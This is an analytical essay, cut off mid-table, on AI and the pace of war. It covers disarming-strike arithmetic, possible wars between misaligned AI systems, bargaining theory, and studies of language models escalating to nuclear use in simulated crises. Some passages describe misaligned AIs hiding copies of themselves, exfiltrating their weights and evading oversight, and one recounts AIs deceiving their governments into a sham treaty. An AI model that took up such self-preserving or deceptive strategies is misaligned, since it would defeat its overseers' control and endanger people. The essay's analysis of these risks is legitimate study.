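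Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which builds Maven, has claimed that a system makes an adversary obsolete if it cuts the time between detecting and destroying a target from hours to seconds. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported the claim in April, and Iran's conduct since then is evidence against it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

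Lacey could fairly object that the Iran war does not test his theory, since people approved the targets, the software did not rewrite itself, and no swarms of a million drones arrived on the first morning. The war can't show what AGI would do, but it does bear on the more common claim that faster targeting brings faster victory. The fighting continued even though one side had a huge lead in targeting, control of the air and a successful strike on the enemy's leader, which are close to the best conditions that advocates could ask for short of AGI.

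Alternatively, the United States may have chosen an aim in the Iran war that no air campaign could achieve quickly, with or without AI. India won its 1971 war in 13 days, but it had a limited aim and an army on the ground. If the choice of aim explains the outcome in Iran, the war is stronger evidence of the limits of bombing than of the limits of AI.

### Repair and production

Some of the damage in Iran did not last. According to intelligence summarised by Kyiv Post, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz by the middle of May, about five weeks after the main campaign ended, and around 90% of its underground missile facilities were at least partly working. But Breaking Defense reports that Cooper thought Iran would not begin to rebuild its navy for five to ten years. Replacing a sunk frigate requires a shipyard and takes longer than digging out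 a blocked tunnel entrance.

Repair can limit what fast strikes achieve. Suppose an attacker can close ten sites a day, and the defender reopens each one after five days. From the fifth day on, sites reopen as fast as they close, so no more than 50 are ever shut at once. If the defender has 200 sites, at least 150 stay open however long the campaign lasts. To shut all 200 at once, the attacker would need to close 40 a day, with four times as many aircraft or missiles. Choosing targets faster would not help if the aircraft are already flying as often as they can.

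This is an argument for one enormous opening attack, since 200 strikes on the first day would close every site before any repairs were finished. It is also a reason for the defender to build more sites, dig them deeper and keep bulldozers nearby.

If the opening attack fails, the war starts to depend on factories. Ruzic writes that Russia can replace a lost Lancet within days, and that its engineers can change the design within weeks of seeing how it performs. A destroyed Western weapon takes months or years to replace. He attributes much of this delay to approvals, contract negotiations and coordination among allies. New Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment.

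Approvals and negotiations count as decision time, even though they look like part of production. AI might help with them, but Ruzic's comparison suggests that much of the delay comes from institutions that want to avoid risk. Russia and Ukraine move faster because they accept more failures and test new designs in combat. A government could do the same without better AI, and it would gain little from software that fills in forms faster if it kept all its reviews. Scharre similarly thinks the largest barrier to automated war is the time militaries need to work out how to use new technology.

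Weapons manufacturing takes longer to speed up. In the table, replacing a launcher became only 1.3 times faster, because manufacturing took 18 of the 24 months. AI could eventually shorten this stage too, by designing simpler weapons or running robotic factories. But the robots and factories would have to be built first, and a war that began before then would be fought with existing industry.

The same would be true of two misaligned AI systems. Even with no approvals or contracts to wait for, they would depend on chips that spend about three months in a factory, and on large power transformers that can take two years or more to replace. If neither destroyed the other with the weapons and computers they had at the start, the rest of their war would move about as fast as factories could supply them.

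## Whether one blow could decide a war between AI systems

A war between AI systems could end before factories replace any losses, but only if the opening attack leaves one side without the means to fight or rebuild, or if one side agrees to stop. The odds of a disarming first strike, which destroys the opponent's ability to hit back, depend mostly on how many targets the attacker must destroy and whether it can find them all.

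### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an opponent has *n* sites from which it could retaliate or rebuild, and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no site survives is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 95% and there are ten sites, the attacker has about a 60% chance of destroying them all. With 100 sites, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and on average five survive.

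| Chance of destroying each site | All of 10 sites | All of 100 sites | All of 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The more sites an attacker has to destroy, the more reliable each strike must be. To have a 90% chance of destroying every site, it can fail at most about one time in 100 against ten sites, one in 1,000 against 100 sites and one in 10,000 against 1,000.

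Sending more weapons helps if the problem is that weapons miss or malfunction. If each weapon works 95% of the time, sending three per site raises the chance of destroying a given site to about 99.99%, and the chance of destroying all 100 to almost 99%. Extra weapons don't help against sites the attacker hasn't located. If it has located 95 of the 100, the other five survive however many missiles it fires.

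### Hiding against finding

Nuclear forces are the clearest test, because states have spent decades designing them to survive a first strike. Britain usually has one missile submarine at sea, so it relies entirely on that submarine staying hidden. The United States has perhaps eight to ten at sea at a time. If an attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each of eight submarines, it would have a 66% chance of sinking them all. If the opponent also had 100 truck-mounted launchers, and the attacker had the same chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all the submarines and launchers would fall to about 0.4%.

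Missile defence could in principle stop the weapons that survive a first strike, but even a small failure rate would probably let some through. If one submarine fires 80 warheads and the defence stops each with probability 95%, four get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 80 is under 2%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points to the American missile shield of the 1980s, which never came close to being leak-proof despite heavy spending.

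Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to solve both problems, with better sensors and far more interceptors. In reply to such claims, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart these methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Others it cites expect any such advantage to be short-lived because spies would steal it.

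Better sensors are the main reason to think hiding will get harder. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, has written that the world is becoming "one giant sensor", according to Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026). His company makes sensors and drones, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in a RAND report on four competitions that AI could reshape. The competition between hiding and finding matters most for a disarming strike, and they think AI may help the hider. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move real forces while no satellite is overhead. Armies have used such tricks before, as when the Allies misled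 Germany about the 1944 Normandy landings, but they have relied on a few talented people, whereas software could run them all the time.

Decoys can lower *p*, the probability that the attacker destroys a given launcher. If an attacker with 1,000 weapons can't tell 100 real launchers from 900 decoys, it can fire at all of them and still destroy each launcher with probability 95%. With another 1,000 decoys, it can fire at only half of the targets, so *p* falls to about 48% and around 52 launchers survive. This works only if the decoys are cheap and look real to every sensor the attacker has.

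The RAND report also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that AI could find hidden forces. An AI system would have to combine reports from many sensors to track many targets, when most of the data, according to War on the Rocks, is irrelevant, noisy or false. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports, and each extra object or sensor greatly increases that number. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

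That argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and these are enough for most military uses. A disarming strike is an exception, since a system that correctly identifies 95% of targets would be superb in an ordinary battle but would still miss five of 100 launchers. The RAND report's stronger point is that even the most intelligent system cannot analyse information its sensors never collected.

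Few governments would try to disarm a nuclear rival if they had a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of losing cities. A misaligned AI system that placed no value on cities might accept those odds, although it would still have to consider the risk to its own data centres and the power stations that supply them.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, worry more about how slowly today's forces change than about how strong they are. The first of the new American missile submarines began construction in 2020 and is due in 2031, and modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If AI speeds up science, a rival could find a weakness and exploit it long before anyone had fixed it. They recommend many different means of retaliation, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, and accept that this could start an arms race.

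### What an AI system needs to survive

Some parts of an AI system are easy to hide, but its large data centres are not. They are few and cannot be moved, and one that draws 100 megawatts needs high-voltage lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

The software is tiny by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. That fits on a drive the size of a playing card, and a network link of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in under 15 minutes. One copy can run on a server or two rented from a cloud company. Generous and colleagues cite research in which models showed some potential to copy their own parameters out, rent computers and evade oversight, though surviving a determined hunt would take much more than that.

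An AI system might have 20 data centres of 100,000 chips each, plus 1,000 hidden copies running on eight chips each. An attacker that sends two weapons to each data centre, each 95% reliable, has about a 95% chance of destroying all 20. If it also has a 99% chance of finding each hidden copy, its chance of finding all 1,000 is about 0.004%, and about ten are likely to survive. Those ten have 80 chips in total, compared with two million in the data centres before the attack.

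Whether that system has lost depends on what ten surviving copies can do. One surviving submarine can destroy several cities, but a surviving copy with no weapons has to break into something or persuade somebody before it can do any harm, and it thinks with a tiny fraction of its enemy's computing power. The system can still come back, but it may have lost the ability to retaliate, which is what deters an attack.

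The winner could then have to search for the loser's surviving copies. If each copy sets up another every ten days on average, and the winner finds a fifth of them each day, their number falls by about 10% a day and ten copies are down to one in about three weeks. If the winner finds only one in 20 each day, the copies multiply by about 5% a day, and ten become more than 800 in three months. The winner would start with a large advantage, because it would have most of the chips and could cut off power or networks, but it would still have to search a huge number of computers that belong to other people.

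### Flaws that every copy shares

The formula assumes that the sites fail independently, but copies of the same software do not fail independently. If there is a 20% chance that the attacker knows a flaw that disables every copy, the attacker has at least a 20% chance of winning at once, whether there are 100 copies or 100,000. Exploiting a shared flaw is the most plausible way for one blow to succeed in a war between AI systems.

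Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, makes a related observation about today's large cyberattacks. Because worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) repeat the same technique, their attempts on a given target typically all fail or all succeed. He then asks what happens if AI makes every attempt different. Suppose a network has *n* layers of defence and each fails with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through all of them is:

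1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

Here a high power of *p* helps the defender, because the attacker must succeed *n* times in a row. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of a breach. With 25 layers, the risk stays that low against a million attempts.

Attackers that learn are much more dangerous. An intruder that can always repeat its success against a layer needs, on average, only about 13 failed attempts to get through those ten layers, while one that started over each time would need thousands. The defender's best hope is to notice the intruder early. In one of Lohn's examples, a network has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and it detects 5% of attempts. Even 100,000 separate attackers have less than a 5% chance of a single breach.

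If the attacker and defender speed up equally, the gains mostly cancel out, as in Lanchester's equations. Each intrusion has the same chance of success as before, although the attacker can attempt more of them in the same time. A change in their relative speed matters far more. This still assumes that the layers of defense fail independently, but a flaw in the operating system beneath them could open them all at once.

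In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody imagines an extreme case in which one AGI silently eliminates a rival and people notice only that an advanced system has stopped working. This is speculation, and the attack would need a flaw in every copy of the rival and a way to reach them all. The attacker could not reach a copy on a disconnected drive until somebody switched it on. A system that expected such an attack could also keep older versions of itself or run on several kinds of hardware, as Generous and colleagues suggest for weapons, though those versions might then disagree about what to do.

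### Whether more AI favours the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that whether AI favours offence or defence can change as both sides invest more. Their simplest illustration is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker goes around it, so one that covers the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

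They model an invasion in which the attacker can choose among several points and the defender must guard them all. In their example there are ten points, at most one unit of force can fight at each, and an attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. In their similar model of software, a system has ten unknown flaws, each side finds some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The table gives the results for both cases when the two sides make equal efforts.

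| Units of force on each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

More investment first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps, and then the defender, who eventually closes them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to have the same effect, since it lets a side field many more weapons and find many more flaws. So AI could make attacks easier for a period before making them very hard. Rivals using similar AI tools would also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can fix them.

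The result depends on the number of flaws being limited. If AI systems write new code faster than anyone checks it, defenders may never catch up. The RAND report raises the hope that AI will help programmers remove most flaws before release, but ScienceBlog notes that whoever takes over an AI security monitor may gain access to the whole network it protects. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more pessimistic, because an attacker needs only one overlooked weakness. Its argument is strongest for power grids and water systems that run old software. An AI system at war would also depend on this infrastructure.

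Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern holds for missile defence, though it may hold for defence against drone swarms. The two sides' efforts also need not be equal. If the attacker finds nine of the ten flaws and the defender five, the attacker has 4.5 usable flaws on average, nearly twice as many as in the worst row of the table.

An advantage for the attacker might at least make wars short. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier than offence, because they can keep the peace with few arms. When offence is much easier, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. States do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to deter attacks and any war that breaks out is large. For AI systems, this would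 suggest that being able to destroy most of a rival in one strike is worse than being able to destroy all of it or none of it.

### Why rational sides fight

If neither side can disarm the other, the war ends when they settle, which raises the question of why they didn't settle before it started. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the result, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand.

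*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a country that has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. The two are disputing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger side expects 70 from a war (80 minus 10) and the weaker expects 10 (20 minus 10). Any split that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 is better than war for both. This is the bargaining range, and its width equals the total cost of the war.

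Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides might still fight. One is private information. Suppose two sides are dividing a stake worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the stronger side believes it has an 80% chance of winning and the weaker side believes its own chance is 50%, they will want at least 70 and 40, which add up to more than 100. They could close the gap by showing each other what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, and revealing a secret strength may destroy it.

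Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how good its own army had become. It couldn't just tell Russia that its chances were better than Russia thought, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled the plan.

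The other reason is a commitment problem, in which no deal holds because at least one side would later have a reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter betrayal, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

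The possibility of a disarming strike can leave two sides with no settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If A has an 80% chance of winning when it attacks first and a 40% chance when B does, A will accept no less than 70 to keep the peace, and B no less than 50, since B could win 60% of the time by striking first. No division of 100 satisfies both. If both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, so that A's chance is 55% when it strikes first and 45% when B does, each will accept 45 and a deal is possible. In general, peace requires the advantage of striking first to be smaller than the combined cost of the war.

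Fearon distinguishes the gunslinger problem from the fear of surprise attack in Schelling's burglar example. He thinks two sides could usually resolve that fear by talking, because each would rather wait if the other waits. He also doubts that the gunslinger problem alone has caused many wars. Leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks the problem mostly narrows the range of possible deals and so makes other problems worse. This reassurance may not apply to AI systems, whose abilities could change a great deal within a few months.

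Shifts in power also create commitment problems. If A has a 50% chance of winning today and will have 90% next year, B can expect 40 from a war now. Next year A could demand at least 80, which leaves B with 20 or less. A would promise B more to avoid a war today, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site, are commitment problems too. The two sides could toss a coin for the prize if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

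### Which wars run long

In *Logics of War* (2013), the political scientist Alex Weisiger used this distinction to explain why a few wars are so much longer and deadlier than the rest. He drew on statistics covering two centuries of wars between states and on nine case studies. Wars that begin because one side is too optimistic tend to be short, because battles correct the mistake and the sides then settle. Wars that leaders start for domestic political reasons also tend to stay limited, since heavy losses weaken those leaders. The most destructive wars mostly come from commitment problems. A side that fears its own decline, or decides that its enemy can never be trusted, sees little value in a settlement and fights for total victory.

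One of his cases is the war that Paraguay fought against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. The allies had agreed not to make peace until they had overthrown Paraguay's president. Paraguay kept fighting until he was dead, and lost a larger share of its people than almost any other country in a modern war.

Commitment problems would probably be severe between AI systems, because the winner could delete the loser, the balance of power could shift quickly, and no court could enforce a treaty. Weisiger's finding would then seem to predict long wars. But states with commitment problems fight long wars partly because conquering a state takes a long time. Wars between AI systems should still go on until one side is helpless, but reaching that point could take hours if the two systems share a flaw and run in a handful of data centres, or years if both have well-hidden copies and access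 to factories.

### Whether AI systems could bargain better

AI systems might be much better than governments at solving both of Fearon's problems. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examine this possibility in a series of posts. The part that deals with it most directly is by Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

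To solve the problem of private information, he suggests that two systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the two sides needed to reach a deal, so neither would have to reveal a weakness the other could exploit. Japan could not do this in 1904. To solve the commitment problem, the systems could do a "value handshake", jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Neither could then break the deal, because the successor would be in charge.

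Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fight:

- **Time pressure.** Redesigning itself to be easier to inspect could take a system long enough for its rival to pull ahead.
- **Uneven abilities.** Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can examine a rival's inner workings or build a trustworthy successor.
- **Limits of computation.** Some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run expensive simulations of them.

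The hidden copies that help an AI system survive would also make a deal harder to trust. A system could promise to delete every copy but one, and its rival would have no good way to check. A copy sent for inspection might differ from the system that sent it. So a deal would probably have to be good enough that the hidden copies had no reason to break it.

Perfect honesty wouldn't remove every risk. If A binds itself to accept no less than 60 while B, at the same moment, binds itself to accept no less than 50, they fight even though both would have preferred some other split. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments. Systems could reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand to bargain again if the first round fails. A greater ability to make believable commitments could even increase the danger, because it makes threats more effective and therefore more tempting.

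He also describes a proposal to give an AI a "surrogate goal". The AI would react to a harmless threat, such as a threat to simulate clouds, as it would to a threat against the things its overseers care about. An enemy could then make the harmless threat instead, and little would be lost if it were carried out.

An AI system might also like conflict. Clifton thinks it unlikely that a system would see no downside to war, but he describes milder versions, such as a willingness to suffer losses to hurt a rival. Training could produce this by accident if it rewards systems for beating opponents, because harming the opponent then works as well for a system as improving its own performance.

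In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, make a deal. They persuade their governments to sign what looks like a peace treaty, enforced by an AI they designed together called Consensus-1. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals, which is a value handshake much like the one Clifton describes.

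A scenario can show that a deal is conceivable but not how likely it is. These two systems are far more capable than people by the time they negotiate, and Clifton expects bargaining to be easiest then. He thinks the dangerous time is earlier, when systems can already do great damage but can't yet verify each other's promises. Rendall and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble in that earlier period. AI abilities are much harder to count than missiles, and a secret cyberattack may already have crippled one side without its knowledge, so both could go to war believing they will probably win.

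### How the war could end

Consolidation, in which one AI system or merged group holds power without rivals, could happen if the others are destroyed, surrender or merge with it. A stalemate would postpone it. The times in this table are rough guesses based on the steps each route requires.

| Route | What has to happen | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The winner destroys the data centres and every copy that could rebuild | Hours for the data centres, weeks to years for the copies |
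| Surrender | The loser concedes and the winner checks that it has disarmed | Seconds to concede, days to months to check |
| Merger | Both build a joint successor and hand their hardware over to it | Days if software is enough, a year or more if they need new chips |
| Stalemate | Neither side can disarm the other or trust a deal | Until one pulls far ahead or they find a deal |

Surrender looks like the fastest way to end the war, but a system that feared deletion would first need some promise, such as a share of the resources or a place for its goals in the winner's plans. The winner would have to be able to bind itself to that promise, and the result would be a merger on terms unfavorable to the loser.

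A stalemate might be stable. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from examples in nature that powerful rivals with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. The comparison is weak because animals can't copy themselves in minutes or double their strength in a few months. Nuclear-armed states are a closer parallel. They have avoided full-scale war with each other since 1945 while keeping forces that each side believes can survive a first strike.

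Compared with a deal, a war wastes whatever it destroys, including the power stations and factories that people depend on. In the example above, a war over something worth 100 wasted 20. An AI system might see such a loss differently from a government. If a war destroyed half the world's chips and industry, and the winner could double what was left every year, the war would set it back about a year. A system that planned to use those resources for thousands of years might consider that delay trivial.

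Trivial losses would make war more likely, because the bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If each side would lose 10 percent of the value of what is at stake, they can disagree by up to 20 percentage points about who would win and still find a deal. If each would lose 1 percent, a disagreement of three points rules out a deal.

The systems' attitude towards risk could matter even more. For a system that values every extra bit of resources equally, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth as much as half for certain. If it gains less and less from each extra bit, it should prefer half for certain. For example, if the value it gets is the square root of its share, a 50% chance of everything is worth only as much as a quarter for certain. Two such systems with equal chances of winning would both prefer peace at any split that gave each more than 25%,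 even if war destroyed nothing. Nobody knows which kind of goals a misaligned system would have.

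## How AI systems behave in simulated crises

Nobody has seen misaligned AI systems decide whether to fight each other, but researchers have put AI models in charge of imaginary governments and recorded what they did. Such tests can reveal two kinds of escalation. In escalation by choice, a model takes a more aggressive step when it could have held back. In escalation by interaction, as in a flash war, each side responds to the other until the fighting goes further than either would have taken it alone. Asking a model a single question can measure only escalation by choice, because interaction requires at least two players and several rounds.

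### From human players to language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which the militaries relied heavily on autonomous systems. People played the governments and chose how much freedom to give their machines, and some used that choice to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is evidence that interaction between autonomous systems can cause escalation, but the game was exploratory and people made the political choices.

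Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let researchers replace the human players. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had AI agents run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight countries. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences.

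Researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran 150 simulations, ten per model from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at the start, even in the calm world, and none of them clearly de-escalated later. They also built up their militaries, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in their 60 simulations. In the calm world, GPT-3.5 used them about once per simulation and GPT-4-Base about 20 times. GPT-4-Base once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

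The researchers measured escalation by adding up points for each action: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Fifteen acts of posturing therefore count as much as one nuclear strike. In the calm world, GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2, although only Llama 2 used violence. The gap in scores is probably due in part to Llama 2 taking about a third as many actions. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are easier to interpret than the scores.

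Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The countries had conflicting goals from the start, actions took effect without delay, and different prompts could have made the agents more or less aggressive. However, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 across 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5.

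People might also escalate in these games. Rivera and colleagues did not test human players, though they cite research in which people playing similar games were more cautious. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models and human experts directly, using a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, with the models sometimes more aggressive. But the models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decisions, so the gap between models and people is hard to treat as a fixed property of the models.

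### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who argued in 2018 that AI would favour attackers, has since run the most detailed of these tests on recent models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

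On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves, which began with hinting at nuclear weapons, carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that escalated the action by up to three steps. The opponent saw the result but was not told that it was an accident.

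In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target. In 76%, at least one side threatened to destroy the other's cities. No model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved some concession. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, in about 7% of moves. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

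Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 of 20 it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons. An accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

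In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to accidents and concludes that the model held back from choosing all-out war even when it faced defeat. In three footnotes, however, he writes that GPT-5.2 did choose it, so the evidence for this restraint is weak. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and Claude never did.

The effect of deadlines matters for very short wars. A player that cares only about winning and is certain to lose when the game ends should prefer a desperate move with a 10% chance of success to another turn of restraint. A government that expected to lose within hours might reason the same way, and Horowitz worries that states fearing a sudden conventional defeat might do so.

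But Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think, so the experiment does not test the effect of speed. He also notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened in a scenario where each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction".

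The scoring also rewarded escalation, because a player lost territory if it held still while its rival escalated. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that favours it, but weaker evidence about a crisis in which leaders also have cities to lose. No people played the game for comparison.

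The scoring does not explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules in the games without a deadline and still held back, even while losing. Two copies of it once played all 40 turns without going beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. The models evidently had different tendencies. Payne acknowledges, however, that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding and that newer versions may behave differently.

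The games also bear on whether AI systems could bargain honestly. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once it moved to higher levels, it did more than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Clifton's proposals for avoiding war rely on AI systems inspecting each other or building a joint successor, and Payne's players could do neither. They had only each other's words and past actions as evidence, and they misled each other much as governments do.

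### One decision at a time

Asking a model for a single decision loses the back and forth of a crisis, but makes it much easier to collect enough answers to compare models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team was from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The researchers asked each question five times and shuffled the options each time.

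Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%).

The models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time. On 42% of the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice across its five attempts. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since the models often mentioned a country's actual policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

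The researchers also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning the option of a large nuclear strike. The additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models. In Payne's games, deadlines had a far larger effect on GPT-5.2.

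Models that were cautious in one area were not always cautious in others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The two-answer format may explain part of this. In a smaller test that included a "None of the above" option, models often rejected both arms-control answers, and every model that did so proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

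Jensen and colleagues stress that they had no human answers for comparison and no correct answers to grade against. Some differences between countries may also reflect sensible strategy rather than bias. A single multiple-choice question leaves out most of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending private messages or asking for more information.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the instructions can matter. Nine models each advised a fictional country in the last round of a game. The country had a nuclear weapon ready, and its opponent had none and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Each model made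 30 decisions for every combination of three situations and four languages.

Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs regardless of language or situation. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often, and their rates sometimes varied widely with the language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

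The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt and the same winning position, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to write its analysis in English and 37% when told to write it in Japanese. Without either instruction, it launched in 40%, so requiring written analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons puts more weight on victims, and the model did use more moral language when it reasoned in Japanese. However, Touchent cannot inspect the training data, and the correlation between moral language and restraint does not show that one caused the other. Launching was also the best move under the rules, so a high launch rate partly reflects how closely a model follows its instructions.

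Kenneth Payne's earlier work found much more restraint. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical crises could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions. In a sports scenario, they chose the equivalent high-risk option 86% of the time when behind. Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy made them more careful.

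### One model, four results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare them without also changing the model.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
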